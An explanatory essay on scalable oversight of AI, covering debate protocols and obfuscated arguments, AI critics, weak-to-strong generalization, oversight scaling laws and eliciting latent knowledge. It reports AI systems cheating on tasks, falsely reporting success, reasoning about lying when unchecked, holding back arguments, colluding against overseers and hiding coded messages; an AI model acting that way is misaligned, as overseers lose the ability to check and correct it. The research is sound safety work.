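The theorem assumes that both systems have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible argument, and that the judge never makes a mistake. It also assumes that the designer can choose a suitable judge for each problem, whereas real debates have to use people. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that experiments are needed to find out whether debate works with human judges.

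The theorem belongs to a tradition in computer science called *interactive proofs*, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look the same to her, and a friend says one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, swaps them or not as she likes, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. So after twenty correct answers, she can be almost certain that the balls differ, even though she still can't see the difference.

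Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a verifier questioning a single prover can also settle every question in PSPACE. But his method requires rewriting the whole question as algebra, which nobody can do when the question depends on a person's judgement. In a debate, the judge can decide the steps that need it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for computations that consult an outside source of answers, so a second debater may not be essential.

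### A flaw that nobody can find

The main obstacle is the *obfuscated argument*, a long, complicated argument that contains a mistake, though neither debater knows where. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who didn't know the physics. Irving told the podcast 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that the team found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to prevent each one, until they found that a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument, which they couldn't prevent. The honest debater could say only that something must be wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw would point to it. Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020.

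For example, suppose one of the AI systems, Alice, falsely claims that 8051 is prime. It argues that no number from 2 to 29 divides 8051, none from 30 to 59 does, and none from 60 to 89 does. If all three claims were true, 8051 would be prime, because if it had a factor above 89, it would also have one below.

Bob can tell that the conclusion is false without finding a factor. If 8051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8051 would leave a remainder of 1, but the remainder is 2,274. A computer can do this calculation quickly even for enormous numbers, but the result doesn't give the factors. With a number as small as 8051, Bob can search for a factor, find 83 and dispute the third range.

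Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes. The remainder test is still quick, but no known method would find the factors in a practical amount of time. Alice divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that each contains none. Bob knows that one of the claims is false but can only guess which, with a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

The judge can't side with Bob whenever Bob insists there is a hidden flaw. Alice could make the same million claims about a number that really is prime, and Bob could insist just as firmly that one was false. In this example Bob could show the judge the remainder instead, but in physics or engineering Bob's reason for doubt might be a pattern it has learned from thousands of cases and can't explain step by step. Irving thinks any scalable oversight method could run into this problem once AI systems are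 well beyond human ability, because each relies on AI to explain what is wrong with an answer.

### Writing out every step

One response is to ban arguments that leave anything out. Another, related weakness of the 2018 theorem is that the honest debater might need an impossible amount of computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed "doubly efficient" protocols, in which neither the judge nor the honest debater has to do an impractical amount of work.

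Suppose the council has received 10,000 public comments on the flood wall and wants to know how many raise an objection that its report doesn't answer. Council staff could find out by reading every comment, but they don't have the time. A doubly-efficient debate could go like this:

1. The council writes down the procedure: for each comment, decide whether it raises an unanswered objection, then count.
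2. Alice carries out the whole procedure and publishes its verdict on every comment, along with the total.
3. Bob goes through the same comments and points to one verdict that it thinks is wrong.
4. A member of staff reads that comment and decides.

Alice can't hide a flaw from Bob, because every step is written out and small enough for a person to judge. To find a mistake, Bob has to do about as much work as Alice did. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win with a practical amount of work, even against an opponent that does exponentially more. Their protocols also cover steps with a random element, such as a question that a person might answer differently on different days.

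But this works only if somebody can write down the full procedure and Alice can carry it out in the open. For a large program, Alice would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. AI systems are useful partly because they can reach good answers without doing anything like this.

### Making the opponent estimate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep the short debates of the original method and deal with obfuscation by changing what each side has to do:

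1. Alice, the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. It doesn't have to say which one is false.
3. Alice chooses one of these probabilities and says that it is too high, or that it is too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach something a person can judge.

Bob lost under the old rules if nobody could find the flaw in Alice's argument, but under the new rules Alice loses if nobody can find a flaw in Bob's probabilities. For the 600-digit number, Bob can say that each range has a 99.9999% chance of containing no factor. This implies that, on average, one of the million ranges contains a factor, which is correct. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't show that any particular figure is wrong.

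Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob, using not much more computing power than Alice, can always find probabilities that she can't tell from the truth. Roughly, if Alice has a method for spotting a bad probability, Bob can apply it first and correct the probability. An honest Bob therefore wins on average against false arguments, including obfuscated ones.

An honest Alice is guaranteed to win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't much affect whether the main claim is true. The argument about a million ranges isn't stable, because the number is prime if every range is certain to contain no factor, but probably isn't if each has a one-in-a-million chance of containing one. The protocol therefore rejects this argument even when the number is prime. For primes, Alice can instead use a standard test that picks a number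 at random and does one calculation with it. A prime always passes, while an odd number that isn't prime passes at most a quarter of the time. If Alice argues that nearly all of 20 tests come out in favour, a little doubt about each makes little difference.

In software, Alice would do the equivalent by supplying many tests of its code, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. If Alice can't, Bob gives low probabilities and the judge rejects the code. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since the judge rejects some true claims but doesn't accept false ones. Nobody knows how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments. Irving adds in a forum comment that Alice must also know how to answer the smaller claims correctly. The guarantees apply to the best strategies, and a developer would still have to train systems that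 play them.

The first version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three of the paper's six authors found the error and fixed it in a version dated July 2026. In June, Irving, who had helped design the protocol, told 80,000 Hours that "we don't have a good solution to this problem".

### What experiments have tested

Most of the successful experiments gave the debaters information that the judge didn't have. Irving and colleagues did this in 2018 with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only a few pixels of each picture, and two AI debaters who disagreed about the digit took turns choosing which pixels to reveal.

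Later studies used multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters had read the passage and could quote from it, but the judge saw only their arguments and quotations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used human debaters and judges, and compared debate with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for a single answer that is wrong half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters with both AI and human judges, and compared judges who saw a debate with judges who had neither the passage nor any arguments.

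| Experiment | What the judge lacked | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 6 pixels | Most of the picture | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Irving and colleagues, 4 pixels | Most of the picture | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | The passage | 74%, with one adviser | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | The passage | 48% | 76% |
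| Khan and colleagues, human judges | The passage | 60% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters became more persuasive. Persuasiveness is a danger when a judge hears from only one adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the side arguing for the right answer can be persuasive too, and it has better evidence and arguments to use.

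All of these judges could have answered the questions if they had seen the whole passage or picture. But a person overseeing a system more capable than themselves may have all the evidence and be unable to interpret it. A quotation can settle what a passage says, but a layperson who reads every soil measurement still won't know whether water will seep under the wall.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared the two situations in 2024, using weaker AI models to judge debates between stronger ones. Some tasks hid a passage from the judge. Others, in mathematics, programming and logic, hid nothing, but the judge was less capable than the debaters. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task, though this is a weak comparison because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only where the judge lacked the passage,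 and the results elsewhere were mixed.

Much stronger models haven't clearly changed this picture. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, November 2026) reported little or no benefit from debate over a single AI judge on a task where people do poorly even with all the material in front of them. Irving said in June that when models argue back and forth, their accuracy collapses after a couple of turns, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. He concludes that current experiments don't yet show how debate between superhuman systems would go. They may miss its dangers as well as its benefits. In the forum comment, he says that most experiments since 2020 have been too small or too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so the absence of such arguments from recent results is poor evidence that the problem has gone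 away.

Debate can also fail because of the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) requires each speech to keep the same evidence, accusation and conclusion, while a "style plan" changes how the speech connects the facts to the conclusion. If style alone can change a verdict, debaters trained to win will learn which styles work. Irving describes the same risk in Go, where a program trained for long enough against one weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent but then loses badly to a strong one. In debate training, a system likewise keeps improving against the same kind of judge.

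### A safety case built on debate

Irving and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worked out what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results.

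The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They use debate to judge the agent's actions throughout, and continue training it on the results. Before anyone uses the paper, the agent has to win several further debates about whether the paper contains false claims.

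The argument has four parts:

1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. Its error rate stays low while it is in use.
4. The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

The fourth part is needed because debate is expected to keep the error rate low, not to eliminate errors. If the agent gets 1 decision in 1,000 wrong and makes 5,000 decisions before its next round of training, the developer must be able to survive five wrong decisions. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent chooses these errors to do as much harm as possible. That risk is acceptable for an agent in a sealed data centre, but not for one that could cause a catastrophe with a single mistake.

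They say openly that nobody can make this case convincingly yet. The gaps include:

- **Holding back.** An agent could avoid making certain good arguments in training, so that training never reinforces them. Developers would need evidence that the agent isn't passing up wins, and nobody knows how to get it reliably. One idea is to keep Alice fixed, give Bob extra training and see whether Alice starts to lose.
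- **Obfuscated arguments.** The case needs a proof that the debate protocol prevents them. With prover-estimator debate, it also needs evidence that most of the questions have stable arguments, and Buhl and colleagues leave the space for this evidence blank.
- **Human judges.** Random mistakes average out in training, but shared biases don't. Developers can measure bias on mathematical questions with known answers, though people may have different biases on questions without them.
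- **Truths that don't break into steps.** An experienced researcher may know that an experiment will fail without being able to give a chain of reasons. False claims can also break into steps that each look fine. An argument might use "safe" to mean "passed our tests" in one step and "can't do harm" in another, and a judge who sees only one step would miss the switch.
- **Training itself.** The theorems describe what happens when both systems have found their best strategies. Ordinary training methods may never get there.

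These assumptions are demanding, but they are specific enough to work on. A developer who says only that two AI systems check each other's work relies on most of them without stating them.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI is likely to cause human extinction, debated Irving for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that superalignment (aligning AI far more capable than people) is probably beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement, and the two then discussed scalable oversight in depth.

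Yudkowsky's most direct objection to methods like debate, in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, is that setting AI systems against each other stops working once they are capable enough to reason about each other and coordinate. Debate gives Alice and Bob opposite rewards, but they may still share some goals. If both would prefer people to have less control over them, Bob has a reason to let some of Alice's lies pass while still arguing with her about everything else in front of the judge.

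The safety case's check on holding back partly answers this. If Bob is letting lies pass, it is also losing debates that it could win, and enough training should teach it to win them. But a system that understands its training might avoid trying the arguments that training would reward, which is why Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a guarantee a major gap.

Irving made his own case to 80,000 Hours two months before the exchange. He says nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified setting, that any method now in use would reliably supervise a superhuman system, and he doesn't claim that debate works. He hopes mathematical models can show which methods would fail before anyone relies on them, since experiments on today's systems can't. Resolution, the research organisation he co-founded, is pursuing several lines of work and needs only a few of them to succeed. He also thinks a system that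 starts out close enough to good behaviour could help supervise its own training and move closer still.

Irving's argument is a good reason to keep looking, because obfuscated arguments went from an observation in 2020 to a precise problem with a partial solution in 2025. But Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions as well as mathematics. Irving himself says that AI companies do hardly any theoretical work, that the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, and that companies racing each other will find it hard to adopt them. If so, the companies might not use a sound protocol even if someone found one. Irving says governments should help slow the race, and so concedes that the institutions would have to change.

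### What debate can and can't make checkable

A debater, like any critic who can point to an error, helps most when the only obstacle to checking is the resources it would take, as with the soil measurements in the flood report. This works as long as Bob can find the mistake and the council trusts the laboratory's records.

Debate can partly make up for a judge's lack of expertise. Bob could point out that the design assumes clay under the wall where the survey found sand, and a councillor can compare the two documents. But an argument about how water moves through sand may never reach a step that a councillor can judge, and the experiments with less capable judges give little reason for confidence that debate would help in that case.

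Debate doesn't make inaccessible evidence available. If neither system has seen the plans for the dam upstream, they can argue about what the operator is likely to do, but the judge will have no source to check their claims against. A debater could still help by showing that the report treats a guess about the dam as a fact.

When people disagree about values, debate can separate out the factual part of the disagreement. The systems might establish that saving the old town would flood 300 hectares of farmland, not 3,000. The residents should decide whether the old town is worth 300 hectares, and a judge who rules on that is only giving an opinion. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions of value from their safety case.

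A forecast for 2050 can contain mistakes that people can check now, such as a wrong rainfall record, and Bob can find those. Even after the systems correct them, two careful forecasts might put the chance of a flood at 40% and 70%. The judge can't look up the answer, so training rewards whichever forecast the judge finds more convincing. If Alice and Bob learned from the same data, they may also share a mistaken belief about the river that neither will challenge.

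## Carrying supervision from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Debate is meant to lead a disagreement to a point a person can check. Developers can also build on what people can check by breaking a task into parts small enough to judge, training AI critics to point out flaws, or training a system on tasks people can supervise and hoping it behaves as well on the rest.

### Breaking a task into parts

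A councillor can't judge a question as big as whether a wall will keep out a five-metre flood. An engineer could split it into three smaller questions: is the wall high enough, will the ground support it, and will the gates close? If the answer to each is yes, it seems to follow that the wall will work.

Approving every part guarantees that the whole is correct only if three conditions hold, as they do in a formal proof. Somebody has to judge every part correctly. The parts have to cover everything, and these three don't, because the river could flow around the end of the wall. The parts also have to fit together. If the engineer tested the ground against the weight of a four-metre flood, all three answers could be right and the wall could still collapse in a five-metre one.

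People are rarely certain about every part of an argument. The chance that at least one part is wrong is never more than the sum of the separate chances of error. If an argument has three parts, each 98% likely to be right, the chance that all three are right is at least 94%. With 200 parts, each 99% likely to be right, the chances of error add up to 200%, so this limit guarantees nothing. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 parts are right is only about 13%.

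Other conclusions rest on several pieces of evidence that point the same way. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss an important example in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*: the judgement that a new AI system isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. As with kernels that share a bug, tests that share a weakness provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. If three independent tests each have a 10% chance of missing such a system, all three will miss it in one case in 1,000. If they rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, they could all miss it in one case in ten. Anyone who treats such tests as independent can therefore be far too confident in the overall conclusion, even if each test report states its own uncertainty correctly. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods for splitting up tasks, including debate, have no satisfactory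 way to combine evidence that is linked like this.

Some parts of a split task also remain hard to judge. For example, part of a safety assessment might be to judge how far results from a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to a much larger one, and experts may disagree about that. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true of AI safety research.

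In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested the method with real participants, using the questions on which an AI model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident. The model broke each question into subtasks and answered them, people answered the ones it was less than 80% sure of, and the model combined the results. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages, 18 on very hard exam questions and 10 on questions that require searching for facts. It didn't rise on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the subtasks covered the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive. Each gain comes from about 30 questions or fewer, so its size is uncertain. But the lack of improvement on deception is discouraging, because overseers most need help with detecting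 it.

### AI critics

AI critics apply Leike's point that people can judge a possible bug more easily than they can find it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested a critic that OpenAI had trained to review programs written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to hide bugs in the programs, and asked for bugs that an AI critic had missed at least once in three tries. The new critic still caught many more of them than experienced programmers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

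McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. Reviewers who saw the critic's criticisms found a serious fault in 24% of the answers it flagged. Second raters working without a critic found one in 6% of "flawless" answers. These figures aren't directly comparable because the 24% covers only flagged answers, although a critic is meant to flag bad answers. Some reviewers may also have believed a false criticism.

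False criticisms are the method's main drawback. A critic that lists more problems catches more real bugs but also reports more false ones. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones.

OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain how they decided which comments it should make. They weigh what a correct comment saves against the time needed to check it and the harm done by a false alarm. Suppose a real bug would take up 60 minutes of a programmer's time later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 17.5 minutes on average (30 − 10 − 2.5), while one with a 20% chance loses 2 minutes (12 − 10 − 4).

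OpenAI therefore set the reviewer to leave out doubtful problems, and accepted that it would miss some bugs. This is sensible for ordinary software, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. The same formula gives a different answer for a flood wall. If a flaw would create 100,000 hours of work for the town, an engineer should spend a day checking a warning that has only a 1% chance of being right.

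By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Bodkin and colleagues knew of no leading developer using scalable oversight protocols in production, but this reviewer is at least a simple, related system. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues also measured how many known bugs the reviewer found with less computing power. Its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test used only bugs people had already confirmed, so it can't show how many bugs both the reviewer and people missed.

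Critics and other AI assistants help overseers only if they can tell good advice from bad. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that when a model was wrong, people who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning were less accurate than people who had no help. Showing people two contrasting verdicts seemed to reduce the problem. In another part of the experiment by Xu and colleagues, seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

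The largest of these studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks related to AI safety. Its result was more worrying, because people corrected the AI's errors less often with the kinds of assistance it tested, even when their overall accuracy rose.

Help can raise a person's overall accuracy while reducing the number of mistakes they catch, because most of the AI's answers are right. Suppose an AI system gets 80 answers right and 20 wrong. Without help, a person accepts 60 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, so 70 of the 100 judgements are correct. With help, the person accepts 79 of the right answers but rejects only 5 of the wrong ones, so 84 are correct. Accuracy rises by 14 points, but the person catches half as many of the system's mistakes. A developer who measures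 only overall accuracy would conclude that oversight had improved.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Decomposition and critics are meant to improve people's judgements. Another approach is to accept that the judgements will be flawed and hope that a capable system learns what its supervisors meant without copying their mistakes. This could work because the system may already be able to do the task, in which case the supervisors only have to indicate which task they want.

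Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI by letting a small AI model stand in for the human supervisor. The small model labelled a set of examples, sometimes wrongly, and the researchers trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured the *performance gap recovered*, the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and the strong model's full ability that the training covers. Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time. The strong model reaches 72% when it learns from the supervisor's labels and 80% when it learns from the correct answers. The share recovered is

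(72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 12 / 20 = 60%.

A score of 0% means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means the supervisor's mistakes did not hurt the strong model's performance.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80% after Burns and colleagues changed the training to reinforce its confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the weaker model's labels. But models usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. This result is the poorest and the most relevant, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

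The experiment may make the problem look easier than it is. A large model has had little exposure to small models' errors, so it may have trouble copying them. Future systems will have learned a great deal about people and could easily predict and repeat what a mistaken person would say. The strong models were also trained on vast amounts of text by people who could do the tasks well, but no such text exists for tasks beyond human ability.

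Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for better ways to train a strong model from a weak model's labels. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap on a task about chatbot preferences. Five days later the AI agents had recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% on a mathematics task and 47% on a coding task. Their second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

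The strong model in these tests had only 4 billion parameters, and the success didn't carry over to a large model. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an attempt with Claude Sonnet 4. One of the agents' better methods improved Sonnet 4's results by half a point, which could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge.

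Even the 97% result depended on having the correct answers. The agents never saw them, but a program used them to score each attempt, and the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked. This scoring is impossible for a task without known answers, because calculating the share recovered requires the figure that was 80% in the example above. The agents also tried to cheat. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak supervisor. The researchers caught and disqualified such attempts, but catching them would be much harder without correct answers to compare them with.

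### From easy tasks to hard ones

Supervisors can also train a system only on examples easy enough for them to label correctly, and hope it learns to do the hard ones too. Earlier studies disagreed about whether this works. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that training on easy questions was almost as good as training on hard ones. In the same year, Sun and colleagues found that models trained to score answers could apply what they learned from easy problems to hard ones, but models trained to produce answers didn't necessarily do so.

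Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) made a more detailed comparison in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the past results of thousands of AI models to sort the questions in six collections into ten levels of difficulty. They then trained models on one level and tested them on the others. What the models learned carried over best to neighbouring levels and less well as the gap grew. When the gap was large, training sometimes made a model worse.

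This doesn't settle the matter for oversight, because the levels measure difficulty for AI models. Kordi and colleagues found little relation between those levels and human measures of difficulty, such as the school year in which pupils meet a question. Overseers want to know whether training carries over from questions people can check to questions they can't, and some questions that people can't check may be easy for a model. The models were also small by current standards. But the study shows that developers can't assume that training will carry over.

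Bowkis and colleagues disagree with people who take the good essays AI systems already write as evidence that skills learned on checkable tasks spread to vaguer ones. Readers can usually recognise good writing even if they can't define it, so developers could train systems directly on readers' judgements. This explanation can't apply to tasks that people systematically misjudge.

### When the overseer falls behind

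People could also supervise an AI system slightly more capable than themselves, which would supervise a slightly more capable one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tried this by passing labels through models of intermediate sizes. It helped considerably with chess puzzles, a little with language tasks, and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how likely a chain is to hold. They had AI models of different abilities play four games, each between an overseer, the Guard, and an opponent trying to get past it, the Houdini. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A Guard rated *G* beats a Houdini rated *H* with probability

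1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

so a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Each model also had a general rating based on which chatbots people prefer. This let Engels and colleagues estimate how well the best possible chain would do if the final Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the first Guard's:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify a secret killer | 13.5% |
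| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

A judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, so the result for debate is not the success it seems. The estimates generally fall further as the gaps grow.

Adding steps to a chain of oversight makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so more steps can raise or lower the overall chance of success. Suppose a game favours the Guard by 400 points when both players have the same general rating, and the final Houdini is 800 points more capable than the first Guard. In a single step, the Guard is effectively 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. With two steps of 400 points, each game is even, and the chance of winning both is 25%. Four steps of 200 points give the Guard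 a 76% chance in each game and a 33% chance of winning all four. With eight steps, the Guard is more likely to win each game, but the chance of winning all eight falls to 27%.

Engels and colleagues found that if the game favours the Houdini instead, a single step is usually best, though it is unlikely to succeed. How the game works therefore matters as much as the number of steps. In three of their four games, greater general ability helped Guards more than Houdinis. In Backdoor Code it helped Houdinis more, but only because more capable models were better at writing working backdoors, not at hiding them.

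These percentages are not forecasts of real accidents, because the Houdinis were models from 2025 or earlier that the researchers had told to play that role, and the calculation treats the steps as independent. In a real chain, a system that got past its Guard would become the next Guard and might let others through on purpose.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

Success on tasks with known answers is evidence about other tasks only if the system behaves the same way when nobody can check it. A system could behave differently without malice, because on tasks where the checkers are always right, it earns the same rewards whether it has learned to give the correct answer or the answer the checkers will accept. Those answers differ only on tasks where the checkers are wrong or can't check.

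Behaviour changes with the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts. The developers could recognise this because they knew that the tasks had no honest solution.

Experiments can reveal other differences if the testers hold back an answer that the overseers don't have. The right design depends on why the overseers can't check:

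- **They lack the expertise.** Non-experts supervise the system, and experts score its work afterwards. Bowkis and colleagues recommend this as a way to test oversight methods.
- **The answer lies in the future.** Researchers give a system a question that people answered after its training data ends. The system can't look up the answer, but the researchers can.
- **Checking costs too much.** An engineer checks a random sample. Checking 300 of the 4,000 soil measurements in the flood report would take 150 hours instead of 2,000. If 1% of all the measurements were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be less than 5%.

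Researchers can also vary what the system expects. They could tell it that an engineer will check its work on a random half of the tasks and that nobody will check the rest. They would then secretly check everything. If it makes mistakes in 2% of the first half and 9% of the second, its behaviour depends on whether it expects to be checked. If the rates are equal, it may behave the same way in both cases, or it may not have believed what it was told. Small clues can reveal that a task is a test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system that does research and names a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the file's purpose to the system being tested.

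Experiments of this kind cannot score answers to questions that nobody can answer in time. Imagine one system that always gives its best answer, and another that does so unless it is sure that nobody could check. A request for a flood forecast for 2050 is easy to recognise as uncheckable. If the second system can always tell which questions are uncheckable, it gives the same answers as the first on every test that anyone could score. A less capable system would sometimes mistake a test for an uncheckable question and be caught giving a worse answer, so testing protects people most from systems that are bad at telling the two apart. To distinguish the two systems in the example, developers would have to understand training well enough to predict which one it produces, or examine a system's internals to find out why it answers as it does.

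## Examining the system instead of its output

People who can't confirm a forecast can still study the system that made it. Its developer can examine the network's *weights* (the numbers set during training) and its *activations* (the numbers it computes while working on a particular question). Often there is also a written record of its reasoning. If this evidence showed that the floods predicted in the report match the system's internal prediction, the council would have a better reason to accept the report, although that prediction could still be wrong.

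### A vault with a camera

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the central difficulty for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research non-profit, using a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and the system chooses actions that lead to footage people like. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the diamond on its pedestal, so the footage looks fine. To predict that footage, the predictor may have to represent the thief and the screen, so its activations may contain the information that the diamond is gone. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting a system to report such information.

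The obvious method is to train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions about the vault. People answer the same questions in cases they can judge, and training rewards the reporter for matching their answers. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

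| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen | The diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last case. Including that case in the training would penalise the direct translator for being right, because the people supplying the answers would be fooled and say "yes".

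Training may also favour the human simulator because it is simpler. *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that the problem is hardest when the predictor's concepts are very different from human ones. The direct translator must then learn a complicated translation, while the human simulator needs only the footage and a model of how people reason. If the flood system answered questions this way, it would tell the council what a well-informed engineer would conclude from the data, even if its own model of the river implied otherwise.

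### What the proposed remedies achieved

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for training methods that would produce a direct translator. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. A proposal won if it dealt with every counterexample ARC had listed so far, and ARC then found new counterexamples to the main families of winning ideas.

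One idea was that small changes in the world should lead to small changes in an honest answer. For example, a thief might raise the screen faster in each of ten thefts, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the film. A direct translator would report all ten times that the diamond has gone, but a human simulator would switch to "safe" on the tenth theft, although it hardly differs from the ninth. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answer jumps when the predictor's activations barely change. But an honest reporter's answers could jump too if the predictor stores its information as sentences, because adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but reverses its meaning.

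Another idea was to reward the reporter if a second AI system found its answers useful, for instance in protecting the camera from tampering. A dishonest reporter could earn that reward by hiding a code in its choice of words. ARC considered ways to strip out such codes, but a reporter could still hide information in its answers to questions that people can't settle. A third idea was to limit how many of the predictor's activations the reporter may read. That fails whenever working out what a person will believe takes fewer activations than working out what is true.

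Nobody has observed these counterexamples in a real network. ARC wants a method that works in the worst case, and says that some of its counterexamples rest on additional pessimistic assumptions. So the contest didn't produce a guaranteed method, but it also didn't show that every system trained on human answers becomes a human simulator. The council can read a reporter's answer, but can't confirm it without knowing which kind of reporter gave it.

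### Reading a model's working

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* is the most readable evidence of how a system reached an output. OpenAI published reasoning from a test in which a model had to submit another copy of its "private" survey answers to an "AI Safety Review Board". The model wrote, "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie", and then considered whether there might be a hidden evaluation. Such reasoning gives overseers clear evidence about whether a system behaves differently when nobody can check.

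A chain of thought that shows nothing wrong is much weaker evidence, because a model can leave things out. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

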